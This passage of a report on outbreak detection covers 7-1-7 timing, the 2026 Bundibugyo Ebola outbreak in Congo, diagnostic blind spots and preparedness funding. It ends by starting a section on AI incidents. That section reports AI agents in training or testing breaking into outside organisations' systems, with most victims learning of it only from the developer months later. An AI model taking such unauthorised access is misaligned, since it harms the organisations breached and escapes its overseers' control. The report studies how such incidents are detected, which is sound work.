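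A high score supports much less, because it may show that guidelines exist and that laboratories have the right equipment, but not that people will use them in time. In *A Public Health Preparedness Logic Model*, Stoto, Nelson and colleagues (2017) distinguish a health system's capacities, which are its resources, from its capabilities, which are its ability to use them. Self-assessed scores can also rise when performance is most in doubt. Satria and colleagues expected scores to fall after the first year of COVID-19, but 98 of the 154 countries they studied gave themselves higher scores in 2020 than in 2019. Some of those countries had probably bought equipment and trained staff during the emergency. Of the 56 countries whose scores did not rise, 26 were rich, and Satria and colleagues think these may have begun to judge themselves more strictly.

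Direct evidence of performance is scarce because serious emergencies are rare and differ greatly from one another, as *The European experience with testing and surveillance* points out. A health ministry may face only one major outbreak in a decade. Simulation exercises and reviews of real outbreaks can partly fill the gap, and *Assessing public health preparedness and response in the European Union* suggests that they may expose weaknesses that scores obscure. For example, organisers might simulate a cluster of deaths in a distant district without telling the capital, then count the days until a national official hears of it. A delay of three weeks would reveal a weakness even in a state with a high score.

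## How the 2026 Ebola outbreak went unnoticed

A real outbreak is better evidence than a questionnaire of how well a country detects disease, if someone later works out how long each step took. The 7-1-7 target is a standard for such reviews. The 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is hard to judge against it, because on one reading of the dates Congolese officials detected the outbreak within the seven days the target allows, and on another they took at least two months.

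### How to time an outbreak

Resolve to Save Lives, a health organisation in New York, developed the target, and WHO has made it one of its own measures of progress for 2025 to 2028. To apply it, officials establish four dates, which Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues define in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (2023):

- Emergence is the day on which the first patient, or the first whom investigators can link to the outbreak, fell ill. For a disease that is always present in the country, it is the day on which cases rose above a level set in advance.
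- Detection is the day on which anyone first recorded the event, in any system.
- Notification is the day on which a report first reached a public health authority responsible for acting on it.
- The early response is complete on the day of the last of seven actions, such as sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory and starting infection control in clinics.

The limits for the intervals between these dates are seven days, one day and seven days. Notification here often means telling a district office, so a country can meet the one-day limit without telling WHO.

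An outbreak can count as detected before anyone knows which disease is causing it. According to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a doctor who identifies a suspected case that meets the local reporting rules has detected the event, even if the patient turns out to have a different disease. Laboratory confirmation counts as part of the response, unless the rules make only confirmed cases reportable.

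### What the reviews found

The Alliance cites an earlier review of 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019, in which detection took a median of eight days and notification a median of three. At least half would have missed the seven-day limit for detection.

Bochner and colleagues worked with officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda to review 41 events from 2018 to 2022. The officials reconstructed the dates from existing records, checked them at one-day workshops, and listed what had slowed or helped each step. The limit for detection was met in 54% of the events, the limit for notification in 71%, the limit for the response in 49%, and all three in only 27%.

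| Type of event | Events | Median days to detection | Detected within 7 days | Met all three limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral haemorrhagic fevers | 11 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Diseases preventable by vaccine | 10 | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Respiratory diseases | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Diseases from food or water | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Diseases carried by insects and ticks | 5 | 38 | 1 | 1 |
| Others (animal disease, poisoning) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
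| All | 41 | 6 | 22 | 11 |

Outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, the group that includes Ebola, were detected comparatively quickly, and the slowest of the 11 took 14 days. But these were outbreaks of Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever and Crimean-Congo fever, not Ebola.

The officials named 41 obstacles to detection, of which 25 arose in clinics or communities. The most common, with 12 mentions, was that health workers did not suspect the disease. The officials mentioned slow laboratory confirmation four times, difficult access to remote or violent areas twice, and a new or unexpected pathogen once.

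Cambodia's more recent results are better. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics* covers 58 events there between January 2023 and July 2025. The country met all three limits in 48% of them. It met the limit for notification in 88% and for response in 86%, but for detection in only 62%. Major causes of delay included patients who sought care late and private health workers who did not recognise what they saw.

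### Outbreaks that nobody times

These percentages leave out outbreaks that nobody noticed. Suppose a province has ten outbreaks in a year. Officials notice four within a week and one after a month, and the other five die out unrecorded. The province will report that it detected 80% of its outbreaks on time, although the true figure is 40%. If it then recruits village volunteers who find the other five, each after three weeks, its reported figure will fall from 80% to 40% even though it no longer misses any.

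Governments picked the 41 events from those for which they had data, which probably made this worse. Bochner and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was not random and that officials reviewing their own work may have wanted to look good. Resolve to Save Lives, whose staff took part in the study, also had a stake in finding that its target is practical.

The date of emergence can also mislead. Investigators find it by tracing infections back from known patients, and a weak investigation may stop at someone who fell ill late in the chain, which makes the delay in detection look shorter than it was. All of these problems mattered in Ituri, the north-eastern Congolese province where the 2026 outbreak began.

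### From Mongbwalu to Kinshasa

On 16 May 2026 the Congolese Red Cross reported that a series of deaths had caused widespread fear since 30 March in the district around Mongbwalu, a busy mining town in Ituri, according to allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026), an article from Deutsche Welle. The victims had high fevers, nosebleeds and vomiting, and lost consciousness before they died. The Red Cross suspected that the trigger was the body of a Mongbwalu resident, which people had moved from one coffin to another. The data cannot confirm that Ebola killed these people, but under Annex 1 nobody needed a diagnosis to report the deaths.

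By mid-April health officials were worried about Ebola and had samples taken, according to NPR's *Ebola testing has improved in DRC but still isn't nearly enough*. Reuters (2026) reported that WHO experts dated the first suspected death to 20 April and thought the virus had then spread to many people at once at a funeral or a health facility. The first patient investigators have identified was a health worker who fell ill on 24 or 25 April and died in Bunia, the provincial capital.

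The laboratory in Bunia tested the first samples on 30 April. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, who heads the national biomedical research institute (INRB) in Kinshasa, told NPR that they came back negative for Ebola and that more samples came back negative a couple of weeks later. Staff did not at first send the negative samples on for further tests, and Reuters listed this among the missteps that delayed confirmation.

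On 5 May WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu that killed many of its victims, including four health workers within four days. The alert seems to have come from outside the official reporting chain. According to WHO's *Bundibugyo virus disease, DRC (with exportation to Uganda)* (2026), its country office picked up reports of an unusual cluster on social media that day. Event-based surveillance worked, but it was WHO's, and it detected the cluster five weeks after the fear began.

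A rapid response team investigated on 13 May. Two days later the INRB confirmed an Ebola virus in eight samples, and sequencing showed that it was Bundibugyo virus, a rare species. The Congolese government declared the country's 17th Ebola outbreak the same day. By then there had been 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths, according to WHO's first notice on the outbreak (WHO, 2026).

WHO's Director-General determined on 16 May that the outbreak was a public health emergency of international concern, and WHO announced it the next day. Reuters reported that this was the first time a Director-General had done so without first consulting the expert committee. WHO's notice lists following up with the Congolese and Ugandan National Focal Points on the official notification as one of WHO's tasks, so the formal report required by the Regulations may still have been incomplete at the time of the announcement.

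### Three weeks, four weeks or three months

Published estimates of the delay range from three weeks to three months. Most end at confirmation in Kinshasa on 15 May, but they start from different events.

| Starting event | Date | Days to 15 May |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible first infection from an animal | Mid- to late February | About 76 to 89 |
| Deaths begin to cause fear in Mongbwalu | 30 March | 46 |
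| Officials suspect Ebola | Mid-April | About 30 |
| First suspected death | 20 April | 25 |
| First known patient falls ill | 24 April | 21 |
| First samples test negative in Bunia | 30 April | 15 |
| WHO receives the alert | 5 May | 10 |

The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, put the delay at about three weeks, counting from the first known patient. NPR's "month-long delay" fits a count from the first suspicions in mid-April. WHO wrote of a "critical four-week detection gap", but the dates it gave, 25 April for the first symptoms and 14 May for confirmation, are 19 days apart. Elsewhere in the same notice it gives 24 April and 15 May, which are 21 days apart. Either WHO counted from an earlier date or someone miscounted, and news reports have since repeated the four-week figure.

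The February date comes from two kinds of evidence. Researchers at the US CDC reconstructed the early spread and concluded in June that a first infection in the second half of February was plausible, while one in late April was hard to reconcile with the size the epidemic had already reached. In August, WHO's regional director for Africa said the virus's genomes also suggested a start as early as February.

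An earlier start fits the rest of the record better than one in late April. The suspected death on 20 April came before the first known patient fell ill, so if Ebola caused that death, somebody else had the disease earlier. A single infection in late April would also be very unlikely to lead to 246 suspected cases three weeks later, because the virus takes 2 to 21 days to cause symptoms. Three weeks is therefore a fair estimate of the time it took to confirm the first known case, but it is much too low for how long the virus spread unrecognised.

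How the outbreak measures against the 7-1-7 target depends largely on the choice of date. If it emerged on 24 April, detection took no more than six days, because health officials had suspected cases on record by 30 April at the latest, when the laboratory tested the samples. Notification took no time, because the officials who arranged the sampling were themselves a public health authority. Only the response missed its target, because laboratory confirmation came 15 days after notification instead of within seven.

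If the outbreak emerged in late February, its detection by 30 April took about 60 days. If the suspicions of mid-April count as detection, officials detected the outbreak more than a week before its first known patient fell ill. This could not happen in a single outbreak whose first patient was correctly identified. A reviewer who relied on the official first case could therefore record prompt detection and a slow laboratory, even though the virus had probably been spreading for two months.

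### A negative test for the wrong species

The Bunia laboratory used GeneXpert, an automated machine made by the American company Cepheid. Staff load a patient's sample into a cartridge, and the machine copies and detects only the stretches of viral genetic material that the cartridge was designed to find. As MSF Access's *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) explains, the Ebola cartridge recognises only the species once known as Zaire, which has caused most outbreaks.

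The machine in Bunia could therefore have been working, and the technicians could have followed the procedure. The result could also have been correct, because the samples contained no Zaire virus. The mistake was reading "negative for the Zaire species" as "not Ebola".

It was an understandable mistake. Suppose officials thought before the test that there was an even chance that the deaths were due to Ebola. Bundibugyo had caused one of the country's 16 earlier outbreaks, so they might have given it one-sixteenth of that chance and the Zaire species the rest. If the cartridge always finds Zaire and never finds Bundibugyo, the probability of Ebola after a negative result is

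(0.5 × 1/16) / (0.5 × 1/16 + 0.5) ≈ 6%.

The negative result should have reassured officials considerably, but a 6% chance of a disease that killed 30% to 50% of patients in its two earlier outbreaks is ample reason to send samples to Kinshasa. The estimate should also have been higher for Ituri, because the 2012 Bundibugyo outbreak happened in the former Orientale province, which then included Ituri, and the virus is named after a Ugandan district on the Congolese border. The deaths of four health workers within four days should have raised it further.

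In September 2025, the Congolese government declared an outbreak of the Zaire species of Ebola in Bulape, in Kasai province, which ended in December after 64 cases. The Ituri outbreak already had almost four times that many suspected cases on the day it was declared. The outbreaks differed in more than species, since a vaccine exists for Zaire but not for Bundibugyo, the species in Ituri, and Ituri is at war. Still, the country had the same national laboratory and much the same surveillance system in both cases. A country's probability of detecting Ebola, or any other threat that comes in several forms, may be high for the form its tests recognise and very low for the others.

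GeneXpert, the most widely distributed machine of its kind in Congo, is a closed system that only runs tests supplied by Cepheid. When the outbreak began, it could not test for Bundibugyo because Cepheid had no cartridge for it. MSF Access, the arm of Médecins Sans Frontières that campaigns for access to medical tools, wants open machines that can run tests from other developers. Such machines might have helped, but someone would still have had to develop a test for a species that had caused two known outbreaks in nearly twenty years. MSF Access notes that funding for this work rises during outbreaks and falls afterwards.

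Conventional PCR, the method used in Kinshasa, can detect several Ebola species, but it needs a secure laboratory, trained staff and a reliable way to move samples. A simpler South Korean machine called RadiOne was already in the country for testing mpox. Three kits for it can detect Bundibugyo, though only one can tell the Ebola species apart.

The cheapest remedy would have been a rule for patients who appeared to have Ebola but whose cartridge test detected nothing. Staff would have sent their samples to Kinshasa the same day, and the laboratory would have reported "Zaire species not found" instead of "negative". This would have required no new machine, only transport and someone with the authority to enforce the rule.

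### Four days in Uganda

Uganda identified the virus much faster than Congo once it had a patient. An elderly man who had come from Congo entered a private hospital on 11 May with severe symptoms, and staff took a sample that day. He died on 14 May. A government laboratory in Kampala confirmed Bundibugyo virus on 15 May, four days after the sample. In Congo, the INRB in Kinshasa confirmed it the same day, 15 days after the first test in Bunia.

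The comparison is a little unfair to Congo. The Ugandan sample did not have to cross a vast country, and Congolese teams were already investigating by 13 May, so rumours of unexplained deaths across the border may have prompted the Ugandans to test for more than the usual pathogens. Uganda also had more reason to test broadly, because it had the first known Bundibugyo outbreak, in 2007, and has since had several outbreaks of Sudan virus, which the Zaire cartridge also cannot detect.

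Even four days was too long, because the dead man's body had been taken back to Congo on 14 May, the day before the result, and the bodies of Ebola victims are highly infectious. A second traveller from Congo, with no apparent link to the first, tested positive in Kampala on 16 May. Two unconnected exported cases within a week are a sign that the virus had already spread widely.

### What a score could have warned of

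Congo's Joint External Evaluation took place from 23 to 27 October 2023, two and a half years before the outbreak. WHO's *Joint external evaluation of the main capacities of the International Health Regulations*, the resulting 102-page report, is available only in French. This suits the Congolese officials who have to act on it but is less convenient for officials in Uganda and South Sudan, the English-speaking countries that border Ituri.

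Those neighbours would not have learned about the gap in Bunia from the country's mark for laboratories, whether it was good or bad. In the yearly self-assessment, an official could truthfully count Ebola among the diseases the country can test for, since Bunia had an Ebola test. What Kinshasa did in May even fits the description of the top level fairly well. The weakness was that nobody promptly sent the samples to Kinshasa.

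Sample transport has its own indicator, which is more relevant to the problem. But a country can have couriers, cold boxes and a signed agreement with the national laboratory and still lose two weeks because staff believe a negative result.

A state can score 80% on early warning even without a working system at local level. In Ituri, information was held up at that level. People in Mongbwalu were afraid of the deaths about two weeks before health officials became worried.

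A study by Bochner and colleagues suggests that this is a general problem. They matched the obstacles and aids that officials had named with the indicators of the Joint External Evaluation. Of the items they could assign a level, 81% required level 4 or 5, so middling scores are probably not enough for timely detection and response. Forty of the 291 items had no matching indicator, including access to remote or violent areas and low public trust in the health system. People have cited both to explain what went wrong in Ituri.

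### Suspicion, conflict, mistrust and money

WHO and Africa CDC attributed the delay mainly to health workers not suspecting Ebola. Its early symptoms are fever, tiredness and muscle pain, much like those of malaria. WHO's regional director said that clinics had mistaken several early infections for malaria or typhus. Other viruses that cause similar symptoms were also circulating.

This explanation is right about the first weeks but incomplete for the later ones. If the virus first infected a person in the second half of February, the delay divides roughly as follows:

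- About 46 to 59 days passed before health officials suspected Ebola in mid-April.
- Another 15 or so passed before the laboratory in Bunia tested the first samples.
- A further 15 passed before Kinshasa confirmed the virus.

Low suspicion can explain most of the first period but not all of the last, because somebody in Ituri suspected Ebola strongly enough to test for it. The test came back negative, which gave them a reason to stop suspecting it. In their accounts, officials blame the judgement of local clinicians and say less about the cartridge that produced the misleading result, or about who had decided to rely on it.

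The last 15 days made up less than a fifth of the whole delay, or about a fifth if the virus emerged at the end of February. They mattered more than their share of the delay because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases were doubling every two weeks, for instance, a test that detected Bundibugyo on 30 April would have revealed the outbreak when it was about half as large.

The conflict in Ituri clearly made the outbreak harder to detect and contain. WHO's notice describes restrictions on the movement of surveillance teams and problems in transporting samples safely, in a province with more than 273,000 displaced people. But the samples did reach Bunia in April, and nothing suggests that fighting kept them there after they tested negative. Conflict is a better explanation for the slow start and the later spread than for the missed diagnosis.

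Staff can sometimes detect outbreaks promptly in violent places. In *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection*, a study of South Sudan, officials credited health workers well trained in surveillance with helping to detect eight of ten events, and good clinical suspicion with helping to detect five. The study covers only events that were detected, so it cannot show how many others went undetected because of the fighting.

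The evidence on mistrust comes mostly from after the declaration. ABC News' *Deaths in Congo’s Ebola outbreak reach 6,000 as health workers endure attacks* (2026) describes health workers facing violence and misinformation. People who distrust clinics may well have stayed away in March too, which would have hidden early cases, but there is little direct evidence of this. In Mongbwalu, residents were reporting suspicious deaths by the end of April, according to the provincial coordinator for civil society. The problem there seems to have been more that their warnings were not passed on than that people kept quiet.

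Some experts blamed cuts in aid from the United States and other donors. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's Director-General, said in May that it was too early to tell whether the cuts had contributed. They could have reduced the number of people looking for outbreaks or the money for moving samples. They do not explain why the cartridge could not detect the virus, a limit that was already known when funding was higher.

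### The toll by the end of November

Testing improved quickly once people knew what to look for. The number of laboratories able to diagnose the virus grew from two to more than two dozen in six months, according to allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), a joint statement by the agencies involved. WHO reports that the RadiOne machines can give a result in Mongbwalu in under an hour. Some of the first places affected, including Mongbwalu, had largely stopped the spread by November.

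On 17 November, Tedros told the emergency committee that there had been more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in eight provinces (WHO, 2026). His figures were probably a few days old, because WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths for the same date. By 28 November the government had counted 12,254 cases and 6,025 deaths, according to Reuters' *Ebola deaths in Congo exceed 6,000, government data shows*. Only the West African epidemic, which also spread unrecognised for about three months, has been larger.

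Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria have had cases. On 18 November WHO's Director-General accepted the emergency committee's advice that the international emergency should continue. WHO now regards growing insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response (Cullinan, 2026, *Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response*).

Detection of individual patients remains poor. Of the 720 deaths reported in the three weeks to 17 November, 452 (63%) occurred outside treatment centres, often after the patient had spent days among family members whom nobody had warned. Reuters analysed satellite images of two of the worst-affected areas and found that the official death toll there may be far too low.

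## Who pays for detection and who benefits

A test for Bundibugyo virus in Bunia would have protected people in Kampala, Nairobi and Abuja as well as in Ituri, but nobody in those cities would have paid for it. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality. It gives governments a reason to spend less on detection than would be best for the world.

Suppose better surveillance costs a country $100 million a year and prevents, on average, $60 million of harm at home and $90 million abroad. The total benefit exceeds the cost by $50 million, but a country that pays the full cost loses $40 million a year. If other countries together contributed more than $40 million but less than $90 million, both they and the country doing the surveillance would benefit. But each would prefer that the others pay, because an early warning also protects countries that didn't contribute.

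### The price of level 4

*Investing in global health security* (Eaneff, Graeden and colleagues, 2022) estimates that it would cost $124 billion over five years to bring all 196 States Parties to level 4 on all 48 indicators in the first edition of the Joint External Evaluation. The researchers worked at Georgetown University and Resolve to Save Lives, the organisation behind the 7-1-7 target.

The cost model starts from each state's latest scores as of March 2021, which were mostly self-assessments. For every indicator below level 4, it estimates the cost of what the country still had to do. To move from level 3 to level 4 on electronic reporting, for example, a country needs surveillance offices in its provinces or districts, so the model adds up salaries and broadband for one office and multiplies by the number of provinces or districts. Other costs rise with population. The model uses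 the same equipment prices everywhere but adjusts salaries by region.

The estimate depends heavily on how many health workers a country is assumed to need. Published minimums range from 16.5 to 44.5 doctors, nurses and midwives per 10,000 people. The estimate uses the lowest, and staff still account for 66% of the total.

| Countries by income | Cost over five years | Cost per person per year |
|---|---|---|
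| Low | $45.9 billion | $13.37 |
| Lower-middle | $52.5 billion | $3.56 |
| Upper-middle and high | $25.5 billion | $1.24 |
| All | $123.8 billion | $3.20 |

Low-income countries account for about 9% of the people and 37% of the cost. Their governments typically spend around $10 per person per year on all health care, so most could not afford another $13 without help.

Detection is the most expensive part, at $52.4 billion. That includes $23.7 billion for health workers' salaries, $15.9 billion to set up and run national laboratories, and $3.2 billion for field epidemiologists.

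Two other estimates are similar in size. WHO estimated $96 billion for low- and middle-income countries alone, and the consultancy McKinsey estimated $106 billion to $204 billion, which includes developing and manufacturing vaccines.

The $124 billion estimate is probably too low. States tend to overrate their own capacity, which makes the gaps look cheaper to fill. The estimate also doesn't account for inflation or include support for community health workers, who are among the people most likely to notice a run of unusual deaths in a village.

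### Could the money save more lives at home?

*Accountability of Member States for Achieving the IHR Core Capacities* (Legge, 2025) argues that core capacities mainly protect people in other countries. Many poor countries would gain far more years of healthy life by spending the same money on antenatal care, safe childbirth, immunisation or clean water. The pressure to build core capacities comes largely from rich states.

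Legge also objects that poor states must answer for their missing laboratories, while nobody holds rich states to account for raising the risk of outbreaks through global warming, deforestation and industrial farming. During COVID-19, rich states hoarded vaccines and resisted waiving patents while still insisting on core capacities. Legge traces this attitude to the nineteenth-century sanitary conferences, where colonial powers sought to protect their own people from contagion without disrupting trade.

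Legge concludes that countries that benefit should pay more of the cost, which the economics also suggests, but does not reject the Regulations or the idea of accountability.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the benefits of detection fall mostly abroad, because a state that misses an outbreak usually suffers first and most. The claim fits a pandemic virus better than it fits Ebola, which has killed more than 6,000 people in Congo this year and only a handful elsewhere. Nearly all the deaths in the West African Ebola epidemic were also in the three countries where it spread unrecognised.

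But large epidemics are rare, which supports Legge's argument. According to *$290 Million for Infectious Disease Outbreak Response* (Vota, 2026), the West African epidemic cost Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone $2.2 billion in lost growth. At Eaneff and colleagues' rate for low-income countries, core capacities for the three countries' roughly 22 million people would cost about $1.5 billion over five years, or $300 million a year. Even if these capacities prevented the entire loss, the growth saved would by itself cover their cost only if such an epidemic struck every seven or eight years.

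That calculation omits the 11,000 deaths and the measles and cholera outbreaks that the same staff would catch in ordinary years. The result therefore depends heavily on what a surveillance system does between epidemics. Legge gives no figures for either side of the comparison.

The choice is also less stark than Legge suggests. Doctors, nurses and midwives account for about $64 billion, just over half, of Eaneff and colleagues' estimate. A midwife who can report a cluster of fevers also delivers babies, and a nurse who takes blood samples can vaccinate children. The choice is starker for emergency stockpiles or diagnostic rooms at airports, which do little for a village without clean water.

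Donors may make the conflict worse by choosing what to fund. Ramakrishnan describes a major dispute during the negotiations over the 2024 amendments, in which critics said that international help concentrates on surveillance, usually the donors' priority, and neglects the capacity to respond. If the critics are right, donors are paying for the surveillance that warns them and leaving poor countries to pay for treating patients. Ramakrishnan doesn't say how much money goes to each.

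### The penalty for noticing

A country that detects and reports a threat early may also lose trade and tourism as a result. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa and Botswana found a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus in samples taken that month. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. By 26 November, when WHO named the variant Omicron, Britain had already stopped flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. The European Union and the United States soon imposed their own restrictions.

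Omicron was already in Europe when South Africa reported it, as Dutch scientists later found from samples taken on 19 and 23 November. Yet the Netherlands faced far lighter travel restrictions than South Africa, whose government complained that the bans punished it for its skill in genetic sequencing. Britain lifted its ban in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month, when Omicron was spreading widely in both countries.

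Suppose the country in the example at the start of this section expects to lose an average of $30 million a year to bans when it reports what it finds. Its own benefit from surveillance falls from $60 million to $30 million, and the contribution it needs from others rises from $40 million to $70 million. A ban may give the country that imposes it a few days to prepare, but it also raises the cost of getting the next warning.

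Article 43 of the Regulations is meant to limit this. States may go further than WHO recommends only on scientific grounds, and they must explain to WHO any measure that significantly interferes with travel or trade. As with the core capacities, a state that ignores the rule faces no penalty.

It is hard to tell how often fear of travel bans keeps governments quiet, because successful concealment leaves no record. South African scientists reported two more Omicron subvariants in 2022, even after the bans. But they work in universities and public institutes where publishing is routine, and a government that controls its country's only laboratory might behave differently.

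### Uganda in 2026

Uganda found its first imported Ebola case within four days and had only 20 confirmed cases and two deaths before its outbreak ended (Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting*, 2026). By the end of May, the United States, Canada, the Bahamas, Jordan and Bahrain had nonetheless barred many travellers from Uganda as well as Congo (MyJoyOnline's *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises*). In Kampala in June, Tedros called such restrictions unnecessary because Uganda was reporting openly, and said they mainly hurt its economy (allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda*, 2026).

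All of these bans except Jordan's also covered South Sudan, which borders Congo but apparently had no confirmed cases, so Uganda might have faced bans even if it had reported nothing. But Uganda still got little credit for finding its cases quickly, and a government has less reason to pay for detection when it sees countries treated the same whether or not they detect cases.

Uganda also imposed restrictions of its own, closing its border with Congo to most travellers on 27 May against WHO's advice (Muhumuza, *Uganda Closes Its Border With DR Congo* (2026)). WHO opposes closures because they push people towards unmonitored informal crossings, and many footpaths cross this border. Cargo was exempt, but trucks still waited days to return to Uganda at the Bwera crossing, where traders deal in tomatoes, fish and other goods that spoil (allAfrica, *Uganda's Movement Restrictions Cripple Cross-Border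 Trade* (2026)).

In October, Uganda began requiring citizens returning from Congo to quarantine for 21 days at their own expense, according to *Uganda Tightens Ebola Border Controls* (Onen, 2026). The rule penalizes individuals much as bans penalize states. A trader who cannot afford three weeks in quarantine has a strong reason to take a footpath and tell nobody, which makes an infection harder to find. Uganda threatens to prosecute illegal entrants, but this also gives those who have already crossed a reason to avoid clinics.

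Its government had reason to worry, because the first patients in both Kenya and Nigeria had passed through Entebbe airport on 3 October. Free quarantine, with some compensation for lost income, would protect the public at least as well and give people less reason to hide.

### The Pandemic Fund

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, is the main international fund devoted to these capacities. By June 2026, 28 governments and other donors had pledged nearly $3 billion, according to the Pandemic Fund (2026). In three funding rounds it awarded $1.4 billion to 67 projects covering 128 countries, with 44% going to sub-Saharan Africa. Applicants had asked for more than six times the money available.

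The Pandemic Fund's third round, in February 2026, provided $499.6 million for 20 projects. Single-country grants ranged from $12 million for Tajikistan to $25 million for countries such as Bangladesh and Malawi (Pandemic Fund, 2026).

All the grants support surveillance, laboratories or the health workforce. The Fund's summary of its results does not break down the total by these three areas, so the share for surveillance and laboratories is unclear.

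Cameroon's project combines a $23.5 million grant from the Fund with $112.3 million from development partners and $24 million from the government, according to *Biya regime secures $160m to improve disease detection and emergency response* in Cameroon Concord News. Over three years, it is meant to improve 50 laboratories, upgrade three national reference laboratories, strengthen sample transport and digitise community surveillance in more than 40 municipalities. For a population of about 29 million, the total comes to $1.80 per person per year, about half of Eaneff and colleagues' estimate for lower-middle-income countries.

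The Fund claims that its $1.4 billion "unlocked" another $10.1 billion, of which $4.0 billion comes from countries' own budgets. Some of that money might have gone to the same purposes anyway. Even if all of it is new, the total of $11.5 billion is only about 12% of what Eaneff and colleagues think low- and lower-middle-income countries need.

The Fund also depends on voluntary pledges. When it was starting up, donors had given $1.4 billion, while WHO and the World Bank put the need at $10.5 billion a year, according to Gold (2022), in *The pandemic readiness fund is short on cash*. The Trump administration has continued to support it, according to CSIS's *Priya Basu, the Pandemic Fund* (2026), but the Fund's finances remain fragile.

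Emergencies can also divert money from preparedness. After the Ebola declaration in May, the Pandemic Fund's board made up to $220.6 million available for the response. About 80% of this was to come from projects already under way in Congo and other countries, according to the Fund's *Statement from the Voting Members of the Governing Board* (2026). Countries had won these grants to prepare for future outbreaks, though some of the response spending may still leave them with better laboratories.

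### A mechanism still under construction

The 2024 amendments to the Regulations established a Coordinating Financial Mechanism to analyse what states need, help them find existing sources of money and encourage new ones, but no state has to pay into it.

The mechanism has existed in law since September 2025. Governments also want it to serve the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025. They then asked a working group to take the first steps towards setting up the mechanism, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The group has yet to settle an annex to the agreement on sharing pathogens and the vaccines and tests that result from them. WHO reports that in May 2026 states postponed a decision on the annex until a special session later that year or the Assembly of May 2027. The agreement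 cannot open for signature before then.

A 2024 policy brief from T20 Brasil, a network of think tanks linked to the G20, noted that it was unclear whether the Pandemic Fund would become the mechanism or governments would create a new body. The Fund's leaders feared that a new body would duplicate their work. Neither option would solve the main problem, which is the shortage of donor money.

### Less aid from 2025

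By June 2025 the United States, long the leading funder of global health security, had largely withdrawn from global health collaboration, according to The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025). With its departure, WHO lost its historically largest contributor. WHO's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–2027, down from the $5.3 billion first proposed, but raised their membership fees by 20% (WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025)).

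The cuts affected WHO's emergency work. Donors funded only 58% of its emergency appeal in 2025, and its emergency workforce shrank by 23%, Ramakrishnan reports. WHO released $29.4 million from its contingency fund that year but received only $10.6 million to replenish it.

Cuts elsewhere can weaken detection too, because clinics that treat familiar diseases may also see the first patients with a new one. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria was $6.7 billion short of its target in December 2025, according to Healthbeat's *How the Global Fund might cover a $6.7B shortfall in donations* (2025). Later pledges reduced the gap to about $5.4 billion.

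WHO missed roughly half of its output targets for 2025 and named disease detection among the more difficult areas (WHO, 2026). It attributed part of the trouble to financial pressure, which had left it with fewer staff and less technical support to offer. It also cited weak national capacity, so how much harm the cuts did cannot be determined from these figures.

Some American money is still available. In May 2026 the State Department offered $290 million for projects to detect and contain outbreaks early, Vota reports. But it wanted time-limited surges of help, which are poorly suited to paying a district surveillance officer's salary for twenty years.

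### Has funding raised capacity?

Most of the evidence comes from the Pandemic Fund itself. In its progress report for 2024–2025, the Pandemic Fund (2026) lists 353 laboratories established or upgraded, over 400 sample transport systems strengthened and almost 90,000 community health workers trained. Grant recipients also reported better detection, reporting and analysis of disease in 71% of projects, but they were assessing their own work. The figures show that the money bought equipment and training, but not that countries notice more outbreaks.

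The Pandemic Fund also says that the share of supported countries meeting the 7-1-7 target rose from 14% to 52%. But the number of outbreaks handled under the target rose sixfold over the same period, so the two figures may describe quite different outbreaks. Neither figure includes outbreaks that nobody found.

The Fund counts Rwanda among its successes. Rwanda contained an outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, within three months, and 22.7% of patients died. The Fund compares this with a historical average of over 85%, but WHO usually puts the average at around 50%, and individual outbreaks have ranged from 24% to 88%. Rwanda did very well on either comparison, but it is unclear how much of that was due to the Fund, since the country already had a comparatively strong health system.

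The Fund looks less effective in Congo, where it had an active project when Ebola spread unrecognised in Ituri. One failure doesn't show that the grant was useless, but a national project can improve many laboratories without ensuring that the one in Bunia sends a negative sample to Kinshasa.

The Fund rejects many applicants, so researchers could compare countries that narrowly won a grant with countries that narrowly missed one. The two groups should be fairly similar at the start. If independent teams then ran the same unannounced exercises in both groups, a difference in how quickly officials noticed the simulated emergency would be much better evidence of whether the grants improve detection than the number of people trained.

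## How AI incidents have been noticed so far

In 2026, several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers) got into outside organisations' systems while developers were training or testing the agents. One victim, the AI platform Hugging Face, noticed the intrusion on its own. The other victims whose experience is on record did not notice until the developer told them, in some cases about three months later.

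### From a trace to a judgement

As with an outbreak, several steps must happen before anyone can act on an AI incident. The event leaves a trace, usually an entry in a computer log. Somebody must then notice it, recognise that an AI system left it, identify the model and its developer, and judge how serious the event was. Different organisations hold the evidence for these steps.

| Step | Who holds the evidence | Skills and access needed |
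|---|---|---|
| A trace appears | The victim, the developer, and any cloud provider whose machines the agent used | Systems that record activity and keep the records for months |
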